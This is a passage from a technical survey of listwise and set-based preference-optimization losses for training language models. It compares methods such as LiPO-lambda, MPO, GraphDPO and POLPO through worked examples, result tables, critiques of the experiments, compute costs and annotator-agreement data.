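and the loss is the cross-entropy −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, where qᵢ is the target. Liu and colleagues call this the softmax loss and identify it with an earlier method, InfoNCA. They set each target to the response's label divided by the sum of the labels. For the Moon responses this gives 43%, 38%, 14% and 5%, while the policy's current shares are 26%, 35%, 21% and 19%. Each implicit reward gets a push equal to the target minus the current share, so A and B go up and C and D go down. The loss is lowest when A leads B by log(0.9/0.8),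 or 0.12, and leads D by log 9, or 2.2. If the target put everything on A, the loss would be the first stage of Plackett-Luce.

The developer has to choose how to turn labels into targets. *ADPO* (Wang, 2025) makes targets proportional to exp(reward / temperature). With the Moon labels as rewards, a temperature of 1 gives targets of 34%, 31%, 19% and 15%. A temperature of 0.1 gives A 73% and B 27%, leaving almost nothing for C and D. Soft targets preserve information about the gaps between labels, but the temperature determines how much a gap of 0.1 affects the targets.

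Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, set a separate target for each criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty, and train on a weighted mixture, so they don't have to reduce conflicting criteria to one ranking first. In DDO-RM, Zhang and colleagues build the target by taking each response's current share of the policy's probability and multiplying it by a factor that grows with the reward model's score. This is the formula for the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective, with the current policy in place of the reference policy. The formula requires a normalising sum, which is infeasible to compute over all possible responses but easy over a short list.

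The next table shows how one training step under each loss divides its upward and its downward push among the four implicit rewards. It ignores side effects through shared parameters.

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on A over D only | +100% | 0% | 0% | −100% |
| DPO on all six pairs | +90% | +10% | −22% | −78% |
| Plackett-Luce | +80% | +20% | −2% | −98% |
| Softmax with label shares | +83% | +17% | −32% | −68% |
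| LiPO-lambda | +39% | +61% | −38% | −62% |

LiPO-lambda is the only loss that raises B more than A, so this step would widen the policy's one mistake, which is ranking B above A. The policy currently ranks B first, where a swap with C or D would lower DCG the most, so the loss puts most of its weight on keeping B above them. That is reasonable if A and B are almost equally good. If the judge underrated the difference between them, LiPO-lambda would correct the order more slowly than the other losses.

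### LiPO's trial of seven losses

Liu and colleagues compared seven losses on the same lists, which removed many of the differences between earlier trials. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in Anthropic's dialogues. The main policy was T5-large (770 million parameters). For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from the SFT policy, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair. Each response's label was its average probability of winning. The pairwise losses used all the pairs from each list. The table shows how often PaLM 2, as the judge, preferred the trained policy's response to the SFT target.

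| Loss | Form | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | pointwise | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | pointwise | 49.3% | 25.7% |
| Softmax (InfoNCA) | listwise | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Hinge | pairwise | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| DPO on all pairs | pairwise | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | listwise | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-lambda | listwise | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The plain Plackett-Luce loss did not beat DPO trained on all pairs, but LiPO-lambda beat it by 1.2 points on summaries and 3.1 on dialogue. The 95% confidence intervals are about one point either way, so the lead on dialogue is clear but the lead on summaries is doubtful. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the leads were 1.4 and 1.0 points. Liu and colleagues also label the Plackett-Luce row "PRO", but their version used implicit rewards and left out PRO's reward gaps, so it was not a full test of PRO.

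The softmax loss did badly on both tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the labels, since the loss works best when only a few items in a list are relevant, as with clicks on search results. The targets were probably also too flat. Average winning probabilities in a list of eight add up to about 4, so even a response that beat all the others would have a target of only about 23%, less than twice the equal share of 12.5%. A version with a temperature might have done better.

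In a separate test of list size on the summaries, most losses improved when the lists grew beyond two responses, but only LiPO-lambda kept improving reliably as the lists got longer. Removing either the label gap or the position from its weight made the results worse.

Human raters gave LiPO-lambda a larger lead than the model judge did. They compared one summary from each of three T5-large policies and chose LiPO-lambda's 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and Plackett-Luce's 16%, with no clear favourite in the remaining cases. On dialogue the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. With the larger policy, LiPO-lambda's lead on summaries shrank to 27% against DPO's 25%.

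Liu and colleagues also trained on human rankings instead of labels from a reward model. They took 2,600 prompts, each with three ranked responses, from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. LiPO-lambda won 27.1% of comparisons with the response that humans ranked highest, DPO won 25.5% and Plackett-Luce won 23.5%. The test had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-lambda's lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

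Two choices in the experiments may make the main results less reliable. The team picked each run's best checkpoint with the same reward model that had labelled the data, and that model's scores were a poor predictor of the preferences of the other judge, PaLM 2. On dialogue, the reward model gave the DPO policy a win rate of 91%, while PaLM 2 gave it 45%. The team selected checkpoints this way for every loss, but the method may favour a loss that follows the reward model's scores closely, as LiPO-lambda does. The team also used the same beta, 0.05, for all seven losses. In trials by Gorbatovski and colleagues, tuning beta for each loss changed scores by several points, more than LiPO-lambda's lead.

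### Later tests on newer models

Zhao and colleagues repeated much of this comparison with newer models and chose beta separately for each loss. Several models wrote responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model labelled them. Each list of eight contained the two best responses, the two worst and four chosen at random from the rest. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained policy's answers to the AlpacaEval questions with those of the policy's SFT model.

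| Loss | Qwen2 0.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best over worst | 58.0% | 74.8% |
| DPO, best over each of the others | 58.7% | 86.7% |
| DPO, all pairs | 57.2% | 82.8% |
| Hinge, all pairs | 61.0% | 83.3% |
| Plackett-Luce | 57.1% | 83.5% |
| LiPO-lambda | 58.7% | 86.1% |
| Soft NDCG | 61.6% | 87.5% |

With 805 questions, sampling error alone is roughly 1.2 to 1.7 points per score. Plackett-Luce and DPO on all pairs are again too close to tell apart. LiPO-lambda leads DPO on all pairs by 1.5 and 3.3 points, much as it did in Liu and colleagues' trial. But with Mistral 7B, DPO that compared only the best response with each of the others did as well as LiPO-lambda, although it ignores the label gaps and the order of the other seven responses. LiPO-lambda's advantage may therefore come mostly from its emphasis on the top of the list. Song and colleagues' finding that the first stage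 of PRO produced nearly all of its gain also suggests this.

Soft NDCG scored highest on both models, but it led the next best loss by less than a point each time. When a separate preference model judged the Mistral responses to other prompts, DPO on all pairs was slightly ahead, at 85.3% to 85.0%. Using more of the ranked responses had a larger effect than the choice among these losses. Every loss that used more than the best and worst responses gained at least 8 points with Mistral 7B, although the win rates are not adjusted for length, so longer answers could explain part of the gain. With Qwen2 0.5B, the benefit on AlpacaEval was small or absent.

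Evidence for the newer soft-target losses is weaker. Sun and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Their loss gave average accuracy 1.0 to 4.8 points higher than DPO. With the 1-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 43.7%, targets based on a single criterion about 45.6%, and an even mixture of criteria 46.2%, so most of the gain came without mixing criteria. Using a list instead of pairs may not explain the gain either, because DPO and SimPO gave that model identical scores on two of the six benchmarks, which suggests that the pairwise runs had barely changed it. The benchmarks also measure whether answers are correct rather than which responses people prefer.

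Wang tested list losses under noisy labels, using small networks instead of language models, with four items to choose from. The reported gains of 12 to 79% are over a "standard DPO" that leaves out the reference policy. DPO as Rafailov and colleagues defined it is Wang's "anchored" pairwise loss with hard labels. The best of three list losses beat that baseline in 9 of 12 settings, and on average put 4 percentage points more probability on the truly best item. Among the anchored pairwise losses, hard labels did better than soft ones in 8 of the 12 settings, including every level of the heaviest kind of noise.

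Zhang and colleagues tested DDO-RM only with two responses per prompt, on a 410-million-parameter model. DDO-RM ordered 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO, but it also learned from a reward model's scores, which DPO did not.

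## Losses over sets, ties and partial orders

Judges often don't supply a complete ranking. An automatic check on a maths answer returns only right or wrong, people may judge two responses equal, and two programs may each pass a test that the other fails. If the loss needs a strict ranking, the developer has to put such responses in some order, and training then treats that order as if a judge had given it. For example, if three of eight answers to a maths problem are right, only 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain a right answer and a wrong one. A strict ranking also orders the other 13 pairs, and 720 different rankings fit the check equally well.

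The alternative is a loss that uses only the comparisons the judge made. To see how such losses differ, suppose the judge had marked each Moon response only as good or bad, so that A and B are tied above C and D.

### One preferred response against several rejected ones

In the simplest case there is one preferred response and several rejected ones, with no order among the rejected. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss for this case, multi-negative DPO:

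L = −log{exp(r̂_c) / [exp(r̂_c) + Σ exp(r̂ⱼ)]}, with the sum over the rejected responses

Here r̂_c is the implicit reward of the preferred response. The formula is only the first stage of Plackett-Luce, and with a single rejected response it is the DPO loss. For A against C and D it gives 0.940. Each training step pushes A up and pushes C and D down by the same total amount, split between them in proportion to exp(r̂), so the one with the higher implicit reward is pushed down more.

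Li and colleagues used the loss on models that take images as well as text, keeping the text response fixed and comparing the right image with three wrong ones. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, three wrong images picked at random raised scores by an average of 22% over the original model, hardly more than the 21% from ordinary DPO on text pairs. Picking wrong images that differed from the right one in varied ways raised the average gain to 30%, although more than a third of that came from one score that doubled. The choice of wrong images therefore seems to have mattered more than using three of them.

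Multi-negative DPO allows only one good response per training example. In the Moon example, a developer would have to leave B out, count it as rejected, or train on A and B in turn.

### Set against set: MPO and SWEPO

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, put all the preferred responses in the numerator:

L = −log[Σ exp(r̂ᵢ) over the preferred responses / Σ exp(r̂ⱼ) over all K responses]

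The fraction is the probability of drawing a preferred response if we draw one response from the list with probability proportional to exp(r̂). For the Moon responses it is 60%, so the MPO loss is 0.509, down from 0.693 before training.

Because only the total counts, one strong response can make up for a weak one. If B's implicit reward rose to 3.0 while A's fell to −1.0, far below C and D, the loss would drop to 0.089. B, which is already ahead of A, also gets more of the gradient's upward push (57%).

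The developer also has to decide where to divide the list. One rule that Gupta and colleagues use splits it at the mean label, which for the original Moon labels is 0.525 and separates A and B from C and D. With labels of 0.90, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.20, however, the same rule would put two nearly equal responses on opposite sides. Their weighted version reduces this problem by adding a multiple of each label's distance from the mean to the response's score, which gives responses far from the mean more influence. With the original labels and a multiple of 1, D's share of the downward push rises from 47.5% to 52.5%. The paper's appendix adds the signed difference instead, which would lower the worst response's share to 42.6% rather than raise it. The method was earlier called SWEPO, a name that later work uses for the weighted version.

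Gupta and colleagues first trained on the fixed responses in UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

| Loss | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.1% | 6.3 | 8.2% | 6.0 |
| DPO | 16.6% | 12.7 | 16.9% | 18.5 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8% | 9.7 | 15.9% | 14.8 |
| One response against the rest | 15.2% | 10.1 | 17.3% | 15.9 |
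| MPO | 18.4% | 13.2 | 18.4% | 18.4 |
| Weighted MPO | 20.3% | 12.8 | 20.1% | 18.5 |

MPO beat DPO by 1.5 to 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, and weighted MPO beat it by more than 3. All three scored about the same on Arena-Hard. MPO's lead is small enough that tuning beta could explain it, but the evidence that weighted MPO improves on DPO is somewhat stronger. GRPO's low scores are weak evidence against it here, because it is not designed for fixed responses.

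In a second trial, instruction-tuned models wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best two and the worst two. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, MPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.0%, against 40.3% for DPO, a much larger lead than in the first trial. That gap of 8.7 points may come more from better labels than from the loss. Gupta and colleagues copied the DPO figure from the paper that introduced SimPO, which came out months before the reward model they used, so the MPO and DPO models almost certainly learned from different judgements. With Mistral 7B Instruct, the gap was only 1.4 points.

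Varying the number of responses gives cleaner evidence, since the loss stays the same. Llama 3's win rate rose steadily as Gupta and colleagues increased the number of responses per prompt from two to eight. They also prove that bias in an attribute such as length shrinks with the square root of the number of preferred responses. The proof assumes that the trained policy reproduces the average of its preferred responses, which the MPO loss does not require.

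### AMPO: choosing which responses to include

A policy can easily write dozens of responses to a prompt, many of them near-copies. *AMPO*, by Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, therefore selects a few for training. The method samples 32 responses, takes the one with the highest reward as the preferred response, and chooses the rejected ones by one of three rules:

- **Bottom-k** takes the k responses with the lowest rewards.
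- **Coreset** sorts the responses into k clusters by meaning and takes the worst of each cluster.
- **Opt-Select** looks for k responses such that every poor response lies close in meaning to at least one of them.

Opt-Select comes with a proof that its choice maximises expected reward. The proof assumes that making one response less likely also makes similar responses less likely, which is plausible. It also assumes that the best response is exempt from this effect, which is harder to accept because in DPO training the chosen response often loses probability along with the rejected one.

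The team trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and used SimPO on the best and worst responses as the baseline.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4% | 26.9 |
| SimPO, best against worst | 47.6% | 34.6 |
| AMPO, bottom-k | 50.8% | 35.3 |
| AMPO, Opt-Select | 51.6% | 37.9 |
| AMPO, coreset | 52.4% | 39.4 |

Training against several of the worst responses instead of one added 3.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and little on Arena-Hard. Spreading the rejected responses across clusters added another 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. The simple clustering rule scored higher than the rule backed by a proof, but only one model was trained with each rule, which is too few to tell which rule is better.

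Like MPO, the baseline policy trained on single pairs learned from fresh samples and a reward model of the same family. It reached 47.6%, close to MPO's 49.0% on the same starting model. This supports the suspicion that much of MPO's lead over the copied DPO score came from the data.

### Three ways to score the same tie

*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, May 2026) introduced GraphDPO, which represents the judgements as a graph with an arrow from each response to every worse response. There is no arrow between responses that are tied or that the judge could not compare. Each response with at least one outgoing arrow has its own multi-negative DPO loss against all the responses it beats, so one good response can't substitute for another. GraphDPO averages these losses.

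For the Moon responses, the loss term comparing A with C and D is 0.940, and the term comparing B with C and D is 0.768. The GraphDPO loss is their mean, 0.854. On a complete ranking of K responses, the GraphDPO loss equals the Plackett-Luce loss divided by K − 1.

With ties, the average no longer corresponds to the probability of any single event. Under the current implicit rewards, A has a 39% chance of beating both C and D, and B has a 46% chance. These events are not independent, because a ranking with C and D near the bottom makes both true, so the product of their probabilities, 18%, is not the probability that both happen.

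*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact probability instead. Its method, POLPO, adds up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all the complete rankings that agree with the judgements. Four rankings put the good responses, A and B, above the bad ones, C and D, because each pair can come in either order. Their probabilities add up to about 25%, and the negative logarithm of that is 1.372.

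The losses sit on different scales, so the useful comparison is along each row.

| Loss | Before training | Now | With B at 3.0 and A at −1.0 | Upward push now, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | 0.693 | 0.509 | 0.089 | 43% and 57% |
| GraphDPO | 1.099 | 0.854 | 0.956 | 53% and 47% |
| Exact likelihood (POLPO) | 1.792 | 1.372 | 1.830 | 55% and 45% |

A low MPO loss requires the policy to give the good responses a high total, while a low GraphDPO loss requires each good response to beat the bad ones. A low POLPO loss requires all the judgements to hold together in one ranking, so the weakest good response matters most. GraphDPO and POLPO both push A harder than B because A is further behind, although neither is given a preference label ranking A above B.

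Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), who work on recommender systems, point out in *Mult-DPO* that the computation needed to sum over all compatible rankings grows exponentially with the number of items tied at the top. They replace the exact likelihood with an approximation that is faster to compute, the probability that k independent draws from the list pick each of the k preferred items exactly once. The resulting loss is never lower than the exact one. For the Moon responses it is 1.734, and the gap narrows when the rejected items score highly. The approximation makes sense for a recommender system user who has liked dozens of films, but it is hardly needed for eight responses from a language model. POLPO works through the 256 subsets of such a list instead of its 40,320 orders, and Yamashita and colleagues found that this added less than 0.1% to training time on code.

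### GraphDPO on mathematics and code

In the GraphDPO trial, Liu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on eight fresh responses per prompt. They labeled the responses automatically, as right or wrong for GSM8K and MATH-500, and by the share of tests the program passed for APPS, a set of programming problems.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.9% | 32.8% | 44.2% |
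| SFT | 84.2% | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| GRPO | 85.6% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| DPO, best over worst | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| PRO | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| MPO | 90.0% | 84.5% | 67.7% |
| SWEPO | 91.3% | 85.0% | 67.4% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |
| GraphDPO with reference solutions | 92.8% | 88.9% | 73.8% |

The last row shows results with a known correct solution added to the top of each graph. Adding it made little difference with eight responses, but with two it raised the GSM8K score by three points.

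A score of 32.8% on MATH-500 is strangely low for a model built to reason at length before it answers. A likely cause, which the paper doesn't mention, is the 2,000-token limit on responses reported in the appendix. Such models often write far more than that on a hard problem, and a response cut off before its final answer counts as wrong. If the test used the same limit, much of the rise to over 80% came from learning to finish within it rather than from better mathematics. In that case, the MATH-500 column may largely measure how well each loss trains a model to keep its responses short.

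The PRO row is the most useful comparison. It is GraphDPO without the graph and the reference solutions, so it ranks tied responses in an arbitrary order. It also lacks the reward gaps of the original PRO. GraphDPO beat it by 3.6, 5.1 and 4.1 points, which is reasonable evidence that ranking tied responses arbitrarily does harm when there are many ties.

A run with two responses per prompt supports this. When one response is right and the other wrong, the GraphDPO loss and the PRO version are both identical to DPO's, so they differ only on ties, which GraphDPO skips. Ties must have been common, since the model already solved 81% of the test problems before this training. GraphDPO scored 88.8%, and the PRO version scored 86.7%.

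The same run makes GraphDPO's lead over DPO harder to interpret. With two responses, GraphDPO is DPO with the ties left out, so the graph cannot explain why it scored higher than the DPO baseline, which used the best and worst of eight responses. Liu and colleagues don't report results for DPO on all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which would have shown whether GraphDPO's way of combining comparisons improves on leaving out ties alone.

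GraphDPO's results on APPS offer some evidence that richer graphs help. Its gain over the untrained model was 16.8 points for problems with two levels of quality among the eight responses, 25.9 for three levels and 36.2 for four or more. But the last group had only 13 problems, and by the paper's counts about 212 of the 329 in the first group must have had no more than one level. The comparison also includes no other loss, so the problems on which a model gets partial credit may be the ones where any training helps most.

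The margins over SWEPO and LiPO should be treated with some caution too. Liu and colleagues describe their lead on GSM8K as about 14 times the standard deviation, but that standard deviation measures only the variation between training runs. With 1,319 test questions, each score also has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, and the lead is 1.1 to 1.5 points. The appendix lists one beta for each benchmark, from 0.002 to 0.5, and mentions no separate tuning for the rival losses.

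### POLPO and checks that conflict

Sorting programs by the share of tests they pass still ranks programs that are good at different things against each other. Yamashita and colleagues give an example with three tests, where the first program passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. The first program beats both others by share of tests passed. Under Pareto dominance, one program beats another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more, so the first program beats the third, but the second can't be compared with either. POLPO sums over the three rankings that put the first program above the third, and the second program's score cancels out.

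They showed why this can matter by training a very small policy to write FizzBuzz and testing its programs on 60 inputs. FizzBuzz prints "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a perfect program in every run, after about 100,000 samples. GRPO with a reward only for perfect programs never reached that level in 512,000 samples, and GRPO with the share of tests passed as its reward reached it in 7 of 15 runs. For the numbers 3 and 11, only the input 33 needed "FizzBuzz", so policies trained on the share of tests could earn nearly the whole reward without solving it. At one point, these policies passed 98% of the inputs on average but almost never passed 33.

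The language-model trials fill the gap in the GraphDPO paper by running both all-pairs DPO and GraphDPO on the same Pareto comparisons. Each score is the percentage of problems or prompts for which the response passed every check. MBPP consists of short Python problems, and IFM5 and MulDimIF test whether a response obeys several instructions at once.

| Method | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B model | APPS (introductory) | IFM5 | MulDimIF |
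|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 62.4% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 57.3% |
| GRPO, reward for passing all checks | 41.5% | 66.5% | 23.6% | 56.4% | 88.3% |
| GRPO, reward for share passed | 42.5% | 66.6% | 23.3% | 57.1% | 89.1% |
| DPO on all pairs | 39.7% | 66.3% | 21.7% | 61.0% | 89.0% |
| GraphDPO | 41.3% | 65.9% | 21.8% | 59.6% | 89.7% |
| POLPO | 44.7% | 67.9% | 25.9% | 61.3% | 90.1% |

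GraphDPO and all-pairs DPO were never more than 1.6 points apart on these five tests, and neither was consistently ahead. Averaging over graph neighbourhoods seems to add little when both losses use the same comparisons and leave out the same ties. A sixth test, MathIF, which combines mathematics with formatting instructions, is an exception, where all-pairs DPO scored 31.9%, GraphDPO 24.8% and POLPO 33.8%.

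POLPO led both by 1.7 to 5 points on code. On instruction following, it led the better of the two by only 0.3 and 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs. Part of its advantage on code comes from the Pareto comparisons. When Yamashita and colleagues kept the exact likelihood but ordered programs by the share of tests they passed, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 44.7% to 42.0%, and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 67.9% to 67.4%.

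GraphDPO also did worse against GRPO here than in its own paper, where it beat GRPO by more than four points on APPS. On this version of APPS and on both MBPP runs, it scored slightly lower than GRPO. The models, test problems and comparisons all differed, and each team presumably knew its own method best.

Both studies used automatic checks and responses freshly written by the policy, so they are only indirect evidence about human preferences. A program either passes a test or fails it, but a tie between two chat responses may mean that they are equally good, that they are good in different ways, or that the rater couldn't decide. Reward models rarely produce exact ties, so a developer would have to choose how small a difference counts as a tie. Pareto dominance can also discard judgements that people would make easily. With one check for correctness and one for brevity, the padded but correct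 Moon response B and the short but wrong D would be incomparable. Liu and colleagues list noisy human preferences among the things they did not test.

### Rankings that may be wrong

Sometimes a judge does give a complete ranking, but part of it is unreliable. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss for this case in July 2026. It keeps the ranking but allows for a probability ρ that it is wrong in the most damaging way:

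L = (1 − ρ) × (Plackett-Luce loss of the given ranking) + ρ × (Plackett-Luce loss of the worst ranking)

The worst ranking is always the reverse of the policy's own order, so finding it requires no search. For the Moon responses, the worst ranking is D, C, A, B, with a loss of 3.871, compared with 2.776 for the judge's ranking. With ρ at 0.1, the robust loss is 2.886.

The second term grows as the policy spreads its scores apart, so it discourages confidence. It also gives the loss a minimum, which the plain Plackett-Luce loss on a single ranking lacks. With two responses and ρ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the policy gives the preferred response a 90% chance of winning. Unlike GraphDPO, the method works without information about which comparisons are doubtful, but it also weakens the sound ones.

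Wu and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses, deliberately corrupting the training rankings. They then measured how well each policy's scores matched clean rankings, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The results below are for Qwen3 8B with ρ = 0.05.

| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
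| Closest pair swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong response on top in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong response on top in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The robust loss performed slightly worse than plain Plackett-Luce on clean labels and helped clearly only when every list had the wrong response on top, which is unrealistic for training data. At more realistic noise levels, the gain was under 0.01, and with ρ at 0.1 the policy did worse than with plain Plackett-Luce in every row. Swapping the closest pair in every list only moderately worsened results with the plain loss, so a doubtful order between two nearly equal responses seems much less serious than the wrong response on top.

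Kendall's τ measures how a policy scores given responses, so a second trial tested the responses it generates. The policy generated its own lists for training, a reward model ranked them, and GPT-4 compared the trained policy's responses with the dataset's preferred ones. Without the robust term, Qwen3 8B's win rate was 25.0% with two responses per prompt and 23.8% with four. With ρ at 0.05, the win rates were 27.7% and 28.9%. Qwen3 0.6B showed the same pattern, but its best ρ was 0.02. The extra responses therefore helped only when the loss allowed for errors in the reward model's ranking and ρ was chosen well, and they added about one percentage point.

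## The data, labels and computation each method needs

Using more responses per prompt also takes more work, because a model usually has to generate them, a judge has to compare them, and both the policy and the reference policy have to process them during training. The table shows what each family of methods needs. A forward pass is one run of one model over the prompt and one response.

| Method | Judgements needed | Numerical scores needed? | New responses sampled in training? | Models in memory | Forward passes per prompt |
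|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model RLHF | Pairs or rankings, to train the reward model | No, the reward model produces them | Yes | First the reward model; then policy, reference policy, reward model and, for PPO, a value model | K to train the reward model; then, for each sampled response, generation plus 4 (PPO) or 3 (GRPO) |
| DPO | Pairs | No | Optional | Policy and reference policy | 4 for one pair |
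| Ranking losses, such as Plackett-Luce | A full order of K responses | No | Optional | Policy and reference policy | 2K |
| Score-weighted list losses, such as LiPO-lambda | A graded label for each response | Yes | Optional | Policy and reference policy | 2K |
| Set-level losses, such as MPO and GraphDPO | Better and worse groups, or a partial order | No, except for weighted MPO | Optional | Policy and reference policy | 2K |

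The counts are for a single update, and PPO repeats the policy and value passes for each further update on the same batch. Generation usually takes longer than any of these passes, because the policy produces one token at a time. Models in training take far more memory than frozen ones, since the training code stores gradients and running averages for every parameter. PPO trains two models in its second stage, while DPO and the listwise losses train one.

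The reference policy never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once, store them and remove the model from memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists this as one way to save memory in DPO. RRHF and PRO have no reference policy and need only K passes.

Listwise losses take no less computation than DPO on all pairs if the DPO code reuses log-probabilities across pairs. The four Moon responses form six pairs, which would take 24 passes as separate training examples. But the six pairs involve only eight different log-probabilities, four from each model, so computing each one once takes eight passes, the same number as a listwise loss.

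### Processing the prompt once

All K responses follow the same prompt, yet ordinary training code processes the prompt again for each of them. Cho (2026), in *Preference Packing*, places the responses one after another behind a single copy of the prompt and blocks each response from seeing the others. The outputs stay the same, but the cost of attention changes. Attention is the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, and its cost grows with the square of the text's length. With a prompt of p tokens and K responses of r tokens each, packing multiplies that cost by

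(p + K × r)² / [K × (p + r)²]

For four responses of 100 tokens to a 600-token prompt, the ratio is 0.51, so packing cuts attention computation by about half. For four responses of 300 tokens to a 100-token prompt, the ratio is 2.6, so packing increases attention computation, as it would for the short Moon question. The formula counts blocked connections, so code that skips them would need less computation than the formula gives.

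On three datasets of preference pairs, packing cut training time by 20 to 22% and peak memory by a fifth to just over a third. In a DPO run on a 72-billion-parameter model, training was 1.53 times as fast with packing alone, 2.62 times as fast with examples grouped by similar length, and 3.22 times as fast with both. All of Cho's tests used two responses per prompt, so the gain for longer lists has been calculated but not measured.

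### How much a ranking contains

A human judge who ranks four responses together can read the prompt and each response once, while someone who judges the six possible pairs as separate tasks may have to read the prompt six times and each response three times.

However, the K(K − 1)/2 pairs in a ranking are not independent. If a judge misreads D and puts it first, that one mistake makes three of the six pairs wrong. Under the Plackett-Luce model, we can calculate how many independent comparisons would give as much information about the scores as one ranking. For responses close in quality, the results are as follows.

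| Responses ranked | Implied pairs | Equivalent independent comparisons | Equivalent comparisons per response read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 1.26 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 1.37 |

A ranking of four therefore gives nearly twice as much information per response read as a single pair, and the gain levels off for longer lists. The calculation assumes that people rank nine responses as carefully as two, which is doubtful. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites advice to ask people about no more than seven options at a time.

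"Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons" compares fitting a reward model to whole rankings with splitting the rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did. It assumes that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a reward model. The first estimator finds the weights that make the observed rankings most probable. The second fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the pairs as if they were independent.

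They proved that both estimators approach the true weights, with an error that shrinks roughly as the square root of d/n for n rankings. With enough data, the whole-ranking estimator is more precise because it uses the correct probability of each ranking. In simulations with three features and up to 500 samples, its error was smaller with four responses, and the gap was wider with nine. For limited data, their proved guarantee is worse for whole rankings by a factor that grows with K², but they attribute this to a loose proof.

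The advantage of fitting whole rankings is probably small in practice. When responses are close in quality, splitting the rankings into pairs would take about 6% more rankings to reach the same precision with four responses per ranking, and about 14% more with nine. The advantage also disappears if the judges do not follow Plackett-Luce. In the earlier example with two copies of one answer, fitting whole rankings gave the wrong scores, while fitting pairs gave the right ones. This may help explain why the plain Plackett-Luce loss did no better than DPO on all pairs in LiPO's trial.

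### Agreement between annotators

People seem to agree more when they compare responses than when they score them. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), annotators judged how well replies were tailored to a reader's opinions. They agreed on 57.3% of preferences between two replies and 44.2% of scores for single replies. Part of that gap may come from the number of options, since annotators are less likely to agree by chance on a longer scale.

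*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which deals with aesthetic judgements, suggests a further reason to be wary of asking people directly for the graded labels used in a score-weighted loss. On a five-point scale, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their use of the two extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. Asking annotators to compare two items instead removes these differences.

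Comparisons are still noisy. In *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), three students compared 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. Any two students agreed on 55 to 58% of the pairs, compared with 33% expected by chance. People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" verdicts were so unstable that the team tested its models only on pairs with a "much better" verdict.

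Rankings can be just as noisy. *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024) had three annotators rank three explanations in each of 104 tasks. Two annotators reached a Kendall's τ of 0.42, meaning they ordered about 71% of the pairs the same way, but agreement among all three was only 0.167. None of these studies had people both rank and compare the same texts, so they don't show which format gives cleaner labels.

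### Time and cost

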